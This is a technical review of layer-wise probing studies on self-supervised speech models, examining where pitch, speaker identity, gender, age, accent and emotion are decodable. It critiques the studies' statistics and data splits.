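With 200 test recordings, the 95% margin of error (about two standard errors) is ±5.5 points at 80% accuracy and ±3.0 points at 95% accuracy. On the validation set, the margins would be ±0.5 and ±0.3 points. Six models classified gender perfectly on the test set, but their true error rates could still be as high as 1.5%.

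Both layers are tested on the same 200 recordings, so only the recordings on which they disagree matter for comparing them. Even if every disagreement favours the same layer, it takes six to rule out chance at the usual 5% level ($2 \times 0.5^6 = 0.03$), so no difference below 3 points can be significant. If the two layers' mistakes were unrelated, the difference would have to be about 4 points at 95% accuracy and 8 at 80% to be significant.

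The layers can't be reliably ranked for gender, because the top scores are all within a recording or two of each other. It is also unclear whether layer 3, 4 or 5 is best for speaker identity. The broad positions of pitch and tempo are more reliable, since chance alone would not put the best pitch layer at 0 or 1 in 11 models. The difference in speaker accuracy between model sizes is also far too large to be noise. On the validation set, the larger models score 94.9 to 98.6% and the 12-layer models score 71.7 to 83.6%. More training audio doesn't explain this difference by itself, since the Plus version of WavLM-Base scores 1.8 points higher than the ordinary version, but the Plus version of UniSpeech-SAT scores 3.4 points lower.

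Chiu and colleagues also seem to have picked the peak layers by their test scores, which inflates those scores. For energy, test accuracy at the peak layer is higher than validation accuracy in all 11 models, by 4.2 points on average. An easier test set is unlikely to explain this, because the gap did not appear in the five speaker-recognition networks they also probed, which output a single vector and so offer no choice of layer. In those networks, test accuracy for energy was 0.6 points lower than validation accuracy on average. This is a reason to distrust HuBERT-Base's late energy peak at layer 11, and wav2vec 2.0-Base's speaker peak at layer 9, where the test score is 5.4 points above the validation score.

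In a larger test, *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) found a different speaker peak for that model. They trained linear probes on four 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 models, each pretrained on a different language, and tested the probes on 10,000 speech segments per language. Speaker accuracy was highest around layers 2 to 4, and it was no higher when the model's language matched the speaker's. They report a margin of ±1 point. The true margin is probably wider, since the segments come from only 40 speakers per language and many are from the same sentences, but it is still much narrower than Chiu and colleagues' margin.

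### Absolute and relative pitch

The pitch labels in TextrolSpeech compare each recording with the whole corpus, so most men will fall toward the low end and most women toward the high end. A probe can therefore predict the labels with some accuracy from gender alone, without detecting whether a speaker's pitch is high for her own voice, which is what matters for intonation.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) tested absolute pitch separately from pitch relative to the speaker. They trained HuBERT-Base and wav2vec 2.0-Base from scratch and probed single frames from transformer layers 1 to 12, with 6 of the 20 speakers held out for testing. One probe predicted a frame's pitch in hertz, and the other predicted whether that pitch was above or below the speaker's own median.

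Probes predicted absolute pitch best at layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 in HuBERT and 0.92 in wav2vec 2.0, which fell to about 0.7 at the worst of the middle layers. For relative pitch, F1 varied little with depth, staying between about 0.80 and 0.86 at every layer, with a slight maximum at layer 7 in HuBERT and layer 5 in wav2vec 2.0. The early peak that Chiu and colleagues found therefore applies only to absolute pitch, and a middle-layer peak in the same encoder for pitch measured against the speaker's own range would not contradict it.

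### Why speaker identification uses the same speakers twice

A speaker-identification probe has one output for each person in the training data, so it can't identify anyone else. Researchers therefore have to use a closed-set test, in which they split the data by recording so that every speaker appears in both the training and test sets. Speaker verification only compares two recordings, so the speakers can be people who weren't in the training data.

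A closed-set score depends on the number of candidates and on what besides their voices distinguishes their recordings. TextrolSpeech combines seven sources, so a probe that can distinguish a volunteer's audiobook from a studio recording can rule out many of the 1,324 candidates without using any information about the voice. Differences in microphone or room can narrow the list further. These cues are strong in the sound itself, as the results for microphone distance showed, so they may partly explain why speaker identity peaks early.

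Gender and age don't need a closed set of speakers, since a probe can learn them from some people and predict them for others. But Chiu and colleagues divided the recordings at random, with about 160 training recordings per speaker, so their gender probe had almost certainly heard most of its test speakers before. This probably matters little for gender, because Rahul and colleagues kept speakers apart and their probe still identified it almost perfectly. For harder traits, speaker overlap can shift the peak towards the early layers, where speaker identity is easiest to read and a probe gains most from recognising the person. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* had to use random splits for corpora without speaker labels, and notes that this may have inflated early-layer accuracy for gender and accent.

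### Trained layers that score below untrained ones

Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, trained linear probes to identify which of 40 LibriSpeech speakers was talking from only a single frame. They compared wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, two versions of WavLM, data2vec (which learns to predict another network's vectors) and CPC, an older recurrent model that predicts upcoming frames. Speaker accuracy varied far more between models than phone accuracy did. Probes on the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec identified speakers less accurately than probes on a HuBERT network with random weights.

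An untrained network can help to identify speakers, and its deeper layers do so better. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because its layers average over the recording. If a frame is $h_t = s + p_t$, where $s$ stays the same for a speaker and $p_t$ changes with each speech sound, then averaging $n$ frames with unrelated $p_t$ leaves $s$ unchanged and divides the variance of $p_t$ by $n$. Self-attention mixes frames even when its weights are random, so a frame in a deep layer can be close to an average of the whole sentence, in which the speaker's voice is clearer.

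The random network therefore shows what the architecture contributes alone. If a trained layer scores below it, training has made the speaker harder to identify with a linear probe, though the information may still be present. The baseline matters most for single frames. A random network adds less when researchers average the frames anyway, as Chiu and colleagues did, although their study has no untrained baseline to confirm this.

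The late layers may also have scored poorly because the models were fine-tuned for transcription, which is known to remove speaker information from the last layers. Mohamed and colleagues list their wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec checkpoints as "base-960h". *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists a wav2vec 2.0 model of that name as fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech after pretraining. If Mohamed and colleagues used that version, fine-tuning could partly explain the low scores. It can't be the full explanation, because Gubian and colleagues found that layers 11 and 12 of a French wav2vec 2.0 model also scored below an untrained network, and they describe all their models as pretrained only.

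Chiu and colleagues report that speaker identity recovers in the final layers of some of their larger models. They don't name these models in the text or test the size of the rise, which would have to exceed 3 points at the very least. A recovery is plausible, since Pasad and colleagues found that the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 become more like its input again, and Gubian and colleagues saw speaker accuracy peak a second time in the final layer of some models. But this evidence is about wav2vec 2.0 and may not apply to HuBERT or WavLM.

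Li and Lee (2026), in *INSPIRE*, looked at the same question without training a probe. For each of 80 VCTK recordings, they ranked about 3,000 others by the similarity of their averaged encoder vectors and checked whether recordings of the same speaker came near the top. In HuBERT-Large and WavLM-Large, performance peaked in the lower to middle layers and then declined. The last layers still put 12% and 18% of the correct recordings in the top ten, compared with 0.35% for a random ranking. Similarity depends on everything in the vector, so a trained probe's accuracy could recover in the last layers even while this measure declines. Since the last layers still beat chance here, Chiu and colleagues' description of them as suppressing speaker identity is too strong if it means that the information is gone.

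### Speaker and phone in separate directions

An encoder that is good at telling speech sounds apart doesn't have to give up the speaker to do it. Take the same sum as before, $h = s + p$, with $s$ for the speaker and $p$ for the phone. A linear probe gives each speaker the score

$$w^\top h = w^\top s + w^\top p$$

If the vectors $s$ and $p$ vary along directions at right angles, a speaker probe can have weights $w$ with $w^\top p = 0$, so a change of vowel doesn't affect the speaker score. In the same way, a phone probe can be unaffected by a change of speaker. Probes can therefore decode both speaker and phone from the same layer, and even from the same frame. Directions that aren't at right angles but don't overlap can also be separated, but the probe must then cancel one against the other, which makes it more sensitive to noise.

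Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that CPC and a similar model encode speakers and phones along nearly perpendicular directions. They averaged the frames of each speaker and, separately, of each phone, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each set of averages varies most. In the larger CPC model, they compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with the closest phone direction. The similarity averaged 0.13, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Random directions in a 512-dimensional space would give about 0.11.

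They then deleted the speaker directions. For a direction $v$ of length one, this means replacing every frame $z$ with $z - (z^\top v)v$. Deleting all 40 speaker directions raised the error in naming the speaker from 0.45% to 82.3%, but raised the phone error only from 25.2% to 25.4%. When they took the directions from 251 other people instead, speaker error rose only to 65.5%, so the probe still named the right one of 40 speakers for about a third of the frames. Evidently, part of what distinguishes a voice lies in directions that can't be found from a different group of speakers.

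Mohamed and colleagues extended the finding to the transformer models. When they removed the speaker directions one at a time, most of the variation between phones remained in every trained model, and less remained in the untrained ones. Models and layers with better separation also tended to have higher phone accuracy, but separation was not reliably linked to speaker accuracy within individual models. Gubian and colleagues also found largely separate directions in all four of their pretraining languages, including for the tones of Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai.

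*InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) reports that linear-probe accuracy for phones in HuBERT and WavLM peaks at layers 7 and 8, while accuracy for speaker identity is highest in early layers and then declines. Phonetic and speaker information can occupy separate directions in every layer, so the decline must have a cause other than phonetic information displacing speaker information. One possible cause is that the training task does not reward keeping speaker identity easy to decode in the upper layers.

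### Gender and age on new speakers

A probe can easily learn to recognize individual speakers instead of the trait it is meant to detect, and this is clearer for age than for gender. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) found in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* that ordinary linear probes for traits such as age did much better on training speakers than on new ones. They therefore compressed each layer's vectors to five numbers before classifying them, and trained the compression step to prevent a second classifier from identifying the speaker.

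With this precaution, traits other than gender were hard to read in the earliest layers of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, and scores rose until just before the middle layers. Probes could identify over 1,000 known speakers almost perfectly, but for new speakers they came close to that accuracy only on gender. Fine-tuning for transcription made gender and age much harder to read in the later layers, while fine-tuning for speaker identification kept both readable.

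*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that probes predicted gender much more accurately than age. With five age groups, the best macro-F1 was 0.397 in Whisper (layer 13 of 24), 0.375 in HuBERT (layer 8) and 0.354 in wav2vec 2.0 (layer 6), against 0.199 for guessing. Gender reached 0.92 to 0.94, at layers 9, 12 and 10 of the same three models. The signal for age in years also seems real but modest. In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026), a probe on Whisper was off by 4.4 years on average, compared with about 7 for always giving the same age.

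The best layer for gender varies widely between studies. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) places it at layer 25 of Whisper-large-v3's 32, with 94.6% accuracy, far deeper than most of the peaks that Chiu and colleagues report. This variation is expected if accuracy differs as little across layers as Rahul and colleagues found.

Sinha and colleagues found early peaks for children's voices, at layers 0 to 7 for age and 1 to 4 for gender. On the CMU Kids corpus, their best layer gave 96.8% accuracy in identifying the child's age, from 6 to 11, compared with 90.0% for simple spectral features. However, the corpus has 5,180 recordings of only 76 children, and they don't mention using different children for training and testing. If the same children were in both sets, a classifier could get the age right by recognising the child. All four encoders had also been fine-tuned for transcription, which,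 as Herron and colleagues showed, weakens age and gender information in the later layers. Both would push the peaks toward the early layers.

In *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech*, Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov (2026) probed the 12-layer encoder of Whisper-small, fine-tuned to transcribe Kazakh, with 806 recordings from 31 people. For age and gender, they tested the probes on speakers who were not in the training data. Gender scores were close to perfect at every layer. Macro-F1 for age was highest around layers 7 and 8, but the layers did not differ significantly ($p = 0.08$ for the linear probe) in a Friedman test, which ranks the layers on each recording and checks whether some consistently rank higher. For speaker identity, the same 31 people had to appear in training and testing, and scores were highest at about layers 2 to 5.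 The overall difference between layers was significant ($p = 0.005$) but tiny, and no pair of layers differed significantly.

Aldabergen and colleagues conclude that age and gender are spread evenly over the layers, but they had too little data to show this for age. Their test's effect size is $W = \chi^2 / (N(k-1))$, where $k$ is the number of layers and $N$ the number of recordings. For the linear age probe, they report $\chi^2 = 18.0$ and $W = 0.020$ with 12 layers, which implies only about 80 test recordings. If a fifth of the speakers were held out, those recordings came from about six people, or roughly one for each of the five age groups. A layer could be much better at recognising age in general and still show no advantage on six voices. The study also didn't probe the original Whisper, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on Kazakh reduced the differences between layers or left them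 unchanged.

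## Accent and dialect

An accent probe, like an age probe, can score well by recognising individual speakers. Accent, unlike age, depends largely on how someone pronounces particular speech sounds, so the layer where it is easiest to decode should be deeper in the encoder than the best layer for speaker identity. Most studies find this, but they disagree about which layer is best for accent, and some use data with very few speakers per accent.

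### Why accent should peak between sound and words

*What Can an Accent Identifier Learn?* (Yang, Shekar and colleagues, 2023) divides accent cues into segmental ones, which concern individual sounds, and suprasegmental ones, such as stress, intonation and rhythm. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an accent classifier to find the common words that best separate accents of Britain and Ireland. "First" and "work" ranked high because Scottish and Irish speakers pronounce the r and Southern English speakers don't. The vowel in "first" also differs, and many Scottish speakers replace the t in "Scottish" with a catch in the throat. In "however" and "other", Southern English speakers weaken vowels that Scottish and Irish speakers keep fuller.

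Each of these cues has to be interpreted in context. A missing r indicates an accent only in a word that is spelled with one, and a vowel's resonances depend on the size of the speaker's vocal tract as well as on her accent. An encoder has to combine many frames to separate these two effects. Near the top, an encoder that represents words may give the Scottish and English pronunciations of "first" almost the same vector, especially if its training rewarded correct transcripts. Accent information should therefore peak in layers after those where information about the speaker's voice peaks, and close to those where information about phones peaks.

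Mean pooling makes the cue small. If phone $k$ takes up a share $f_k$ of the frames and has the average vector $m_k^{(a)}$ in accent $a$, the averages of two speakers reading the same text in accents $a$ and $b$ differ by

$$\bar{h}^{(a)} - \bar{h}^{(b)} = \sum_k f_k\left(m_k^{(a)} - m_k^{(b)}\right)$$

If an accent changes only one vowel, and that vowel takes up 3% of the frames, the average over frames moves by only 3% of the change in that vowel (leaving aside differences in voice and timing). Different words change the share of frames $f_k$ that each sound $k$ takes up, which can easily move the average more than the accent does.

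Not all older work fits the prediction. In Deep Speech 2, a recurrent speech recogniser, the first recurrent layer held the most accent information, according to the literature review in *Accented Speech Recognition* (2022). *Neural Representations for Modeling Variation in Speech* (2020) correlated the distances between pronunciations at each layer with human accent ratings, rather than using accent classes. It also marked every layer whose correlation did not differ significantly from the best one, which many later studies don't do.

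### Accents with one speaker

VCTK, a corpus that accent researchers often use, has 110 speakers of English who each read about 400 sentences, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for VCTK*. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that its Welsh and New Zealand classes have one speaker each. A probe for "Welsh" therefore learns from hundreds of recordings of one voice. It can't be tested on a speaker left out of training, because leaving out the only Welsh speaker would leave no Welsh recordings to train on.

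Koriagin and colleagues probed a text-to-speech model for eleven accents. They acknowledge that the probes for two of these accents partly detect the speaker rather than the accent. The probes for all eleven could also rely on differences in microphone or room, because the accented recordings came from VCTK and the comparison recordings came from a different corpus.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0-Base to identify seven accents of English, one American and six non-native, with four speakers each. At first the model did well on its training speakers and very poorly on new ones, because it relied on speaker identity. To prevent this, they altered the voices in about three quarters of the training batches, scaling the pitch and resonances by random factors of up to 1.4 and changing the balance of frequencies. The model then reached 75.9% accuracy on seven held-out speakers, one per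 accent. A classifier on a learned mixture of the frozen model's layers reached 63.7%, so the model already encoded much of the accent information before fine-tuning.

The test set had 7,762 recordings, but recordings of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ is the number of recordings per speaker and $\rho$ the correlation between the results for two recordings of one speaker, $N$ recordings are worth only about

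$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 7,762 recordings would be worth about 69. The accuracy for each accent also depends on a single person, however many sentences she read.

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Yang and colleagues measured how closely each layer's vectors correlated with phone labels, and trained linear probes to predict how prominent each word was and how strong a break followed it. Fine-tuning mainly changed the top four of the 12 layers. Only layers 11 and 12 improved at representing both phones and prosody, much as they did after fine-tuning for transcription.

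The study's best-known result, that phone representations at layer 9 are strongly accent-specific, has weaker support. The researchers compared two-dimensional maps of the phone vectors by eye, and the published figure covers only layers 1, 5, 9 and 12. They sampled phones from all 28 speakers, including the 21 in the training set, so some of the grouping may reflect voices the model was trained on. The result is for the fine-tuned model. In the original wav2vec 2.0, they saw some grouping by accent at layer 12, for a few vowels.

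### Whisper's peak at layer 22

*Beyond Transcription* reports the highest accuracy of any accent study here. It trains linear probes on the 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v3 to distinguish New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian English, using 600 training recordings per accent and 337 test recordings in total. Accuracy peaked at 97.0% at layer 22 and was at least 95.7% for every accent.

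The appendix gives much lower scores for the neighbouring layers:

| Layer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 59.5 | 63.0 | 64.5 | 79.0 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 78.5 |

Layer 22 is missing from this table. It would have to be 18 points better than layer 20 and 14.5 points better than layer 25, which is hard to believe because each layer only modifies the output of the one below. The two sets of figures probably come from different experiments. In the appendix, every accuracy for a single accent is an even whole number, and the overall score is always the plain average of the four. A test set of 50 recordings per accent, or 200 in all, would produce this pattern. With so few recordings, the differences among layers 20 to 31 are within the margin of error, and all four layers are within 5% of the best score, but the rise from layer 15 to layer 20 is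 too large to be chance.

But even this rise may not be specific to accent. In the same study, layer 0 accuracy was only 55.5% for gender and 58.4% for separating clean from noisy recordings, and both peaked even later than accent, at layers 25 and 27. Gender and noise should be easy to read from early layers, and Aldabergen and colleagues found near-perfect gender scores at every layer of a smaller Whisper model. The low early scores may therefore come from how the probes were set up, for example from averaging over padding or leaving the vectors unscaled.

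The accent data come from westbrook's *English_Accent_DataSet*, which has about 53,000 recordings. The description of the experiment doesn't mention using different speakers for training and testing. *AccentCL* (Tseng, Quamer and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger classifier on layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 of the same frozen encoder and tested it on new speakers from many corpora. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 77.1% on five broad regional groups. The tasks differ, but familiar voices or recording conditions probably helped the linear probe reach 97% accuracy after 2,400 examples.

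Tseng and colleagues also show how much recording conditions can matter. When they dropped their corrections for uneven class sizes and for differences between corpora, balanced accuracy barely changed on the main test set, at 76.0%, but fell from 79.6% to 65.1% on two corpora absent from training.

*Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* provides better evidence for a late peak in Whisper, using 500 German speakers from nine regions. The researchers averaged each person's recordings into a single vector and kept the test speakers out of training. In preliminary probing, layer 23 of Whisper-large-v3 did best. When they instead chose the layer separately within each training set, a linear classifier scored almost the same as with the fixed layer (0.512 against 0.510), so fixing the layer had not inflated the result.

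These scores are unweighted average recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 0.11. Whisper reached 0.489 with a tuned neural network in place of the linear classifier. Age and sex alone gave only 0.141. Recall depended heavily on the number of speakers, ranging from 0.10 for South Franconian, with 13 speakers, to 0.65 for Bavarian, with 100.

### Accent in HuBERT, tested by resynthesis

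Zhong and colleagues tested whether a layer's output retains enough information about accent to reproduce it in synthesised speech. They converted HuBERT-Large's vectors into tokens from a set of 1,024, then trained a synthesiser to generate speech from the tokens and a speaker label. They then combined tokens from, for example, a speaker with a Scottish accent with the label of a Southern English speaker. If the synthesised speech still sounds Scottish, the accent must have come from the tokens, because the label belongs to a speaker with a different accent.

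Accent similarity was measured with a separate accent-recognition model. The speaker's voice survived best in tokens from layer 3 of 24, accent in tokens from layers 6 and 9, and phones in tokens from layers 9 and 12. This is the order that the pronunciation argument predicts. None of the speakers who supplied the test tokens were in the synthesiser's training data. The reported layers are all multiples of three, so the peaks are only accurate to a layer or two.

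Human listeners rated layer-9 speech higher for accent similarity than layer-18 speech. With larger token sets of equal size, the ratings on a five-point scale were 3.61 for layer 9 and 2.39 for layer 18 for an American Midwest accent, and 3.59 and 3.16 for a Scottish accent. However, the layer-9 speech sounded less like the intended voice (2.65 against 3.18), so some of the original speaker's voice probably came through with the accent.

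A second test on the same tokens found a different peak layer. It uses three recordings of one word by three different people, two of whom share an accent, and checks whether the vectors of those two are closer to each other. HuBERT scored highest at layer 12, but its scores were weak at every layer. The two peaks are compatible because a synthesiser can learn to extract information that has little effect on the overall distance between vectors. The German study, which also used HuBERT-Large, chose layer 13, close to the distance test's peak.

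The two studies give conflicting results on whether transcription training removes accent information. Zhong and colleagues found less of it in the tokens of Whisper, and of a HuBERT model fine-tuned for transcription, than in those of ordinary HuBERT. In the German study, Whisper scored 0.489 and HuBERT 0.385. The studies used different Whisper models; Zhong and colleagues used the English-only medium version, in which accent information peaked at layers 12 and 15 of 24. Their conversion into tokens also discards detail, and they trained it on speech close to American English. The German result makes it doubtful that transcription training removes accent information in general.

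### A single feature in place of an accent label

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, probed one feature of African American English. Speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes". Speakers of other varieties of English do this too, so the probe doesn't identify an accent. Because the same person reduces some clusters and not others, recognising the speaker's voice helps the probe much less.

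The study used 6,760 consonant clusters, about half of them reduced, from interviews in Washington, DC and Detroit, and averaged each layer's vectors over each cluster. The probe, a network with 200 hidden units, was tested on new speakers. It typically distinguished reduced from full clusters with 70 to 80% accuracy, compared with 46 to 53% for shuffled labels. In wav2vec 2.0-Base, accuracy peaked at layer 5, dipped, rose again at layer 9 and fell moderately after layer 10. In Whisper-small, which also has 12 layers, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

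The test itself created part of the difference between the classes, because the average covered both consonants in full clusters but only the first in reduced ones. Mojarad and Tang therefore repeated the test with the first consonant alone, and accuracy was still high. Speakers seem to pronounce that consonant differently when another follows, or else self-attention carries the information over from neighbouring frames. An automatic aligner labelled the clusters as full or reduced, so some of the probe's apparent errors may be labelling errors.

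In a second experiment, they trained probes to identify whether the n left in a reduced cluster came from "nt" or "nd". When tested on full clusters, these probes peaked around layer 9, at 93.5% accuracy in wav2vec 2.0 and 95% in Whisper. Mojarad and Tang conclude that the reduced form retains cues to the missing consonant, but word identity is a simpler explanation. They split the training and test data by speaker but not by word, and a frame in the middle layers can contain enough context to identify "want", which always has a t. Limiting each word to 100 examples reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The two rises in the first experiment are therefore better evidence about accent than the high scores in the second.

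*Probing in the Wild* likewise tested for features of articulation instead of accent labels. In a Mandarin model, features with obvious acoustic effects, such as use of the lips or a hissing sound, were about equally easy to decode in every sub-dialect. Results varied more for features that depend on finer spectral detail, mainly because these were easier to decode in Beijing speech. The distinctions may be clearer in Beijing speech, or the training data may contain more of it.

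### Which peaks hold up with new speakers

| Study | Encoder | Peak layer (share of depth) | Speakers kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Transcription* | Whisper-large-v3 | 22 (69%); 25 (78%) in the appendix | Not mentioned |
| *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* | Whisper-large-v3 | 23 (72%) | Yes |
| Same | HuBERT-Large | 13 (54%) | Yes |
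| Same | XLSR, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 | 10 (42%) | Yes |
| Same | WavLM-Large | 24 (100%) | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | HuBERT-Large | 6 and 9 (25–38%) | Yes |
| Mojarad and Tang | wav2vec 2.0-Base | 5 and 9 (42% and 75%) | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0-Base, fine-tuned for accent | 9 (75%) | Not for this result |

The German study found Whisper's late peak at almost the same layer with new speakers, so that result holds up. Familiar voices would be an unlikely cause anyway, since they should help most in the early layers. The 97% accuracy is less well supported. In HuBERT-Large, the best layer for detecting accent ranges from 6 to 13, depending on the test. The layer-9 result for the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 remains unconfirmed, but it is more plausible because Mojarad and Tang found a second rise at the same layer.

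WavLM is an exception because its best layer is the top one. The German paper gives only the chosen layers, not the curves, so the top layer could be a clear peak or the highest point of a plateau.

### From read to spontaneous speech

An accent classifier tested on speakers it wasn't trained on can still do poorly when the kind of speech changes. In the German study, people read digits, commands and sentences, and also spoke freely as if to someone from their home region. When the researchers trained on read speech and tested on other people's spontaneous speech, Whisper's score fell from 0.489 to 0.11. Training on spontaneous speech and testing on read speech gave 0.18. Spontaneous speech isn't much harder to classify in itself, since training and testing on it gave 0.431.

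The same failure occurred when the task was to predict the speaker's home town instead of a region. Whisper's median error rose from 148 km to 363 km, worse than the 242 km from always guessing the average location. The amount of speech didn't explain the drop. Within read speech, new sentences lowered Whisper's score from about 0.48 to 0.40, and a change of microphone lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.27. ECAPA-TDNN, a network trained to recognise speakers, scored only 0.243 on read speech, but its score barely fell when the speaking style changed.

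A classifier scores 0.11 if it assigns every speaker to the same one of nine regions. This would happen if the change of style moved all the vectors in one direction by more than the regions differ from each other. The regional differences would remain, as the 0.431 indicates, but the boundaries learned from read speech would be in the wrong place.

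## Emotion

What an emotion probe can learn depends on how the corpus was labelled. In acted corpora, researchers tell a performer which emotion to express and use that instruction as the label. In the widely used RAVDESS corpus, 24 actors each speak the same two sentences in eight emotions, so a probe can't identify the emotion from the words. In conversational corpora, speakers' words vary with their emotion, and listeners label the emotion afterwards by judging how each speaker sounded. IEMOCAP falls between the two, because its ten actors both perform scripted scenes and improvise.

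Listeners often hear a different emotion from the one the speaker intended. In Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus, 431 speakers acted seven emotions and five listeners judged each recording. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that single judgements matched the intended emotion 66% of the time. The most common of the five judgements matched it for 79% of the recordings.

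Some corpora replace categories with ratings on three scales: arousal (from calm to excited), valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and dominance (from submissive to in control). Anger and joy are both high in arousal but have opposite valence. Researchers usually score predictions of these ratings with the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

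where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between predictions $x$ and ratings $y$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike the ordinary correlation, it also falls when predictions are too high on average or vary too little.

### Emotion peaks in a mostly neutral corpus

Chiu and colleagues also probed their 11 models for emotion categories and concluded that the middle layers represent them best:

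| Model | Peak layer | Share of depth | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0-Base | 5 of 12 | 42% | 92.8 |
| HuBERT-Base | 6 of 12 | 50% | 91.9 |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base | 11 of 12 | 92% | 91.4 |
| UniSpeech-SAT-Base-Plus | 8 of 12 | 67% | 92.3 |
| WavLM-Base | 6 of 12 | 50% | 91.5 |
| WavLM-Base-Plus | 6 of 12 | 50% | 91.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0-Large | 17 of 24 | 71% | 94.8 |
| HuBERT-Large | 14 of 24 | 58% | 94.1 |
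| UniSpeech-SAT-Large | 9 of 24 | 38% | 94.5 |
| WavLM-Large | 11 of 24 | 46% | 95.6 |
| HuBERT-XLarge | 18 of 48 | 38% | 94.5 |

These accuracies are much less impressive than they look. Only 16% of the corpus comes from collections of emotional speech. The other 84% comes from LibriTTS and VCTK, and all of those recordings have the label "natural", meaning neutral. The validation set is a random sample from the same sources, so a probe that always answered "neutral" would score about 84% on it. (The 200 test recordings may have a different mix.)

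Suppose a probe gets every LibriTTS and VCTK recording right. Its accuracy $e$ on the emotional collections then follows from its overall accuracy $A$:

$$A = 0.84 + 0.16\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{A - 0.84}{0.16}$$

If all the probe's mistakes were on emotional recordings, an overall accuracy of 91.4% means that it labelled about 46% of those recordings correctly, and 95.6% means about 73%. Any mistakes on the neutral corpora would make these two percentages higher.

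As with speaker identity, a probe can label some recordings correctly by recognising which corpus they come from. If it could tell the emotional collections from the neutral ones but had to guess among five emotions, it would score about 87%. The reported accuracies are 4 to 8 points higher, so the probes distinguish some emotions. However, the training and test data share speakers, which makes an actor's anger easier to recognise.

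Chiu and colleagues also tested speaker-recognition networks, which learned to give the same person similar vectors whatever her mood. Probes on these networks still classified emotion with 89.7 to 94.4% accuracy, and the best network, CAM++, outperformed all six 12-layer encoders. Overall accuracy can't show whether changes of emotion alter the voice enough to show up in these vectors or whether much of the score comes from recognising speakers and corpora.

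The depth of the peaks is somewhat better evidence than their height. If the probes relied mainly on the speaker's voice or the microphone, emotion should peak in the same early layers as speaker identity. It peaks deeper in 10 of the 11 models. The exception is wav2vec 2.0-Base, whose late peak for speaker identity is doubtful. But audiobook sentences differ in wording from those that actors read for emotional collections, and a probe could detect this difference in the later layers. A stronger test would use only the emotional recordings, with new speakers.

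### The same encoder on fixed and free sentences

In the doctoral thesis *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Li (2025) tested wav2vec 2.0-Base on two corpora without this neutral majority, using 5,500 IEMOCAP recordings in four classes and the 1,440 spoken RAVDESS recordings in eight. The probe was a network with two small hidden layers. Accuracy rose until layer 6 on IEMOCAP and layer 5 on RAVDESS, then fell.

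Li also probed two versions that had been fine-tuned for transcription, on 100 and 960 hours of speech:

| Version of wav2vec 2.0-Base | IEMOCAP: best layer, last layer (%) | RAVDESS: best layer, last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 65.2, 52.9 | 70.6, 59.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 100 hours | 65.0, 60.8 | 69.0, 59.5 |
| Fine-tuned on 960 hours | 65.6, 51.6 | 70.4, 46.6 |

Fine-tuning barely affected the best layer. In the last layer, the longer fine-tuning lowered the score by 13 points on RAVDESS but only one on IEMOCAP. According to Li, fine-tuning replaces information about the sound with information about the words, which can help on IEMOCAP but not on RAVDESS, where every sentence occurs with every emotion. This fits the results, but it doesn't explain why 100 hours of fine-tuning improved the last layer's score on IEMOCAP by eight points. Li suggests that moderate fine-tuning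 balances the two kinds of information.

The middle layer did about as well as a mixture of all layers with learned weights. On IEMOCAP, the original model scored 65.3% with the mixture, almost the same as with its best layer, and on RAVDESS the mixture was two points worse. Li, Mohamied and colleagues (2022) had reached the same conclusion in *Exploration of A Self-Supervised Speech Model*.

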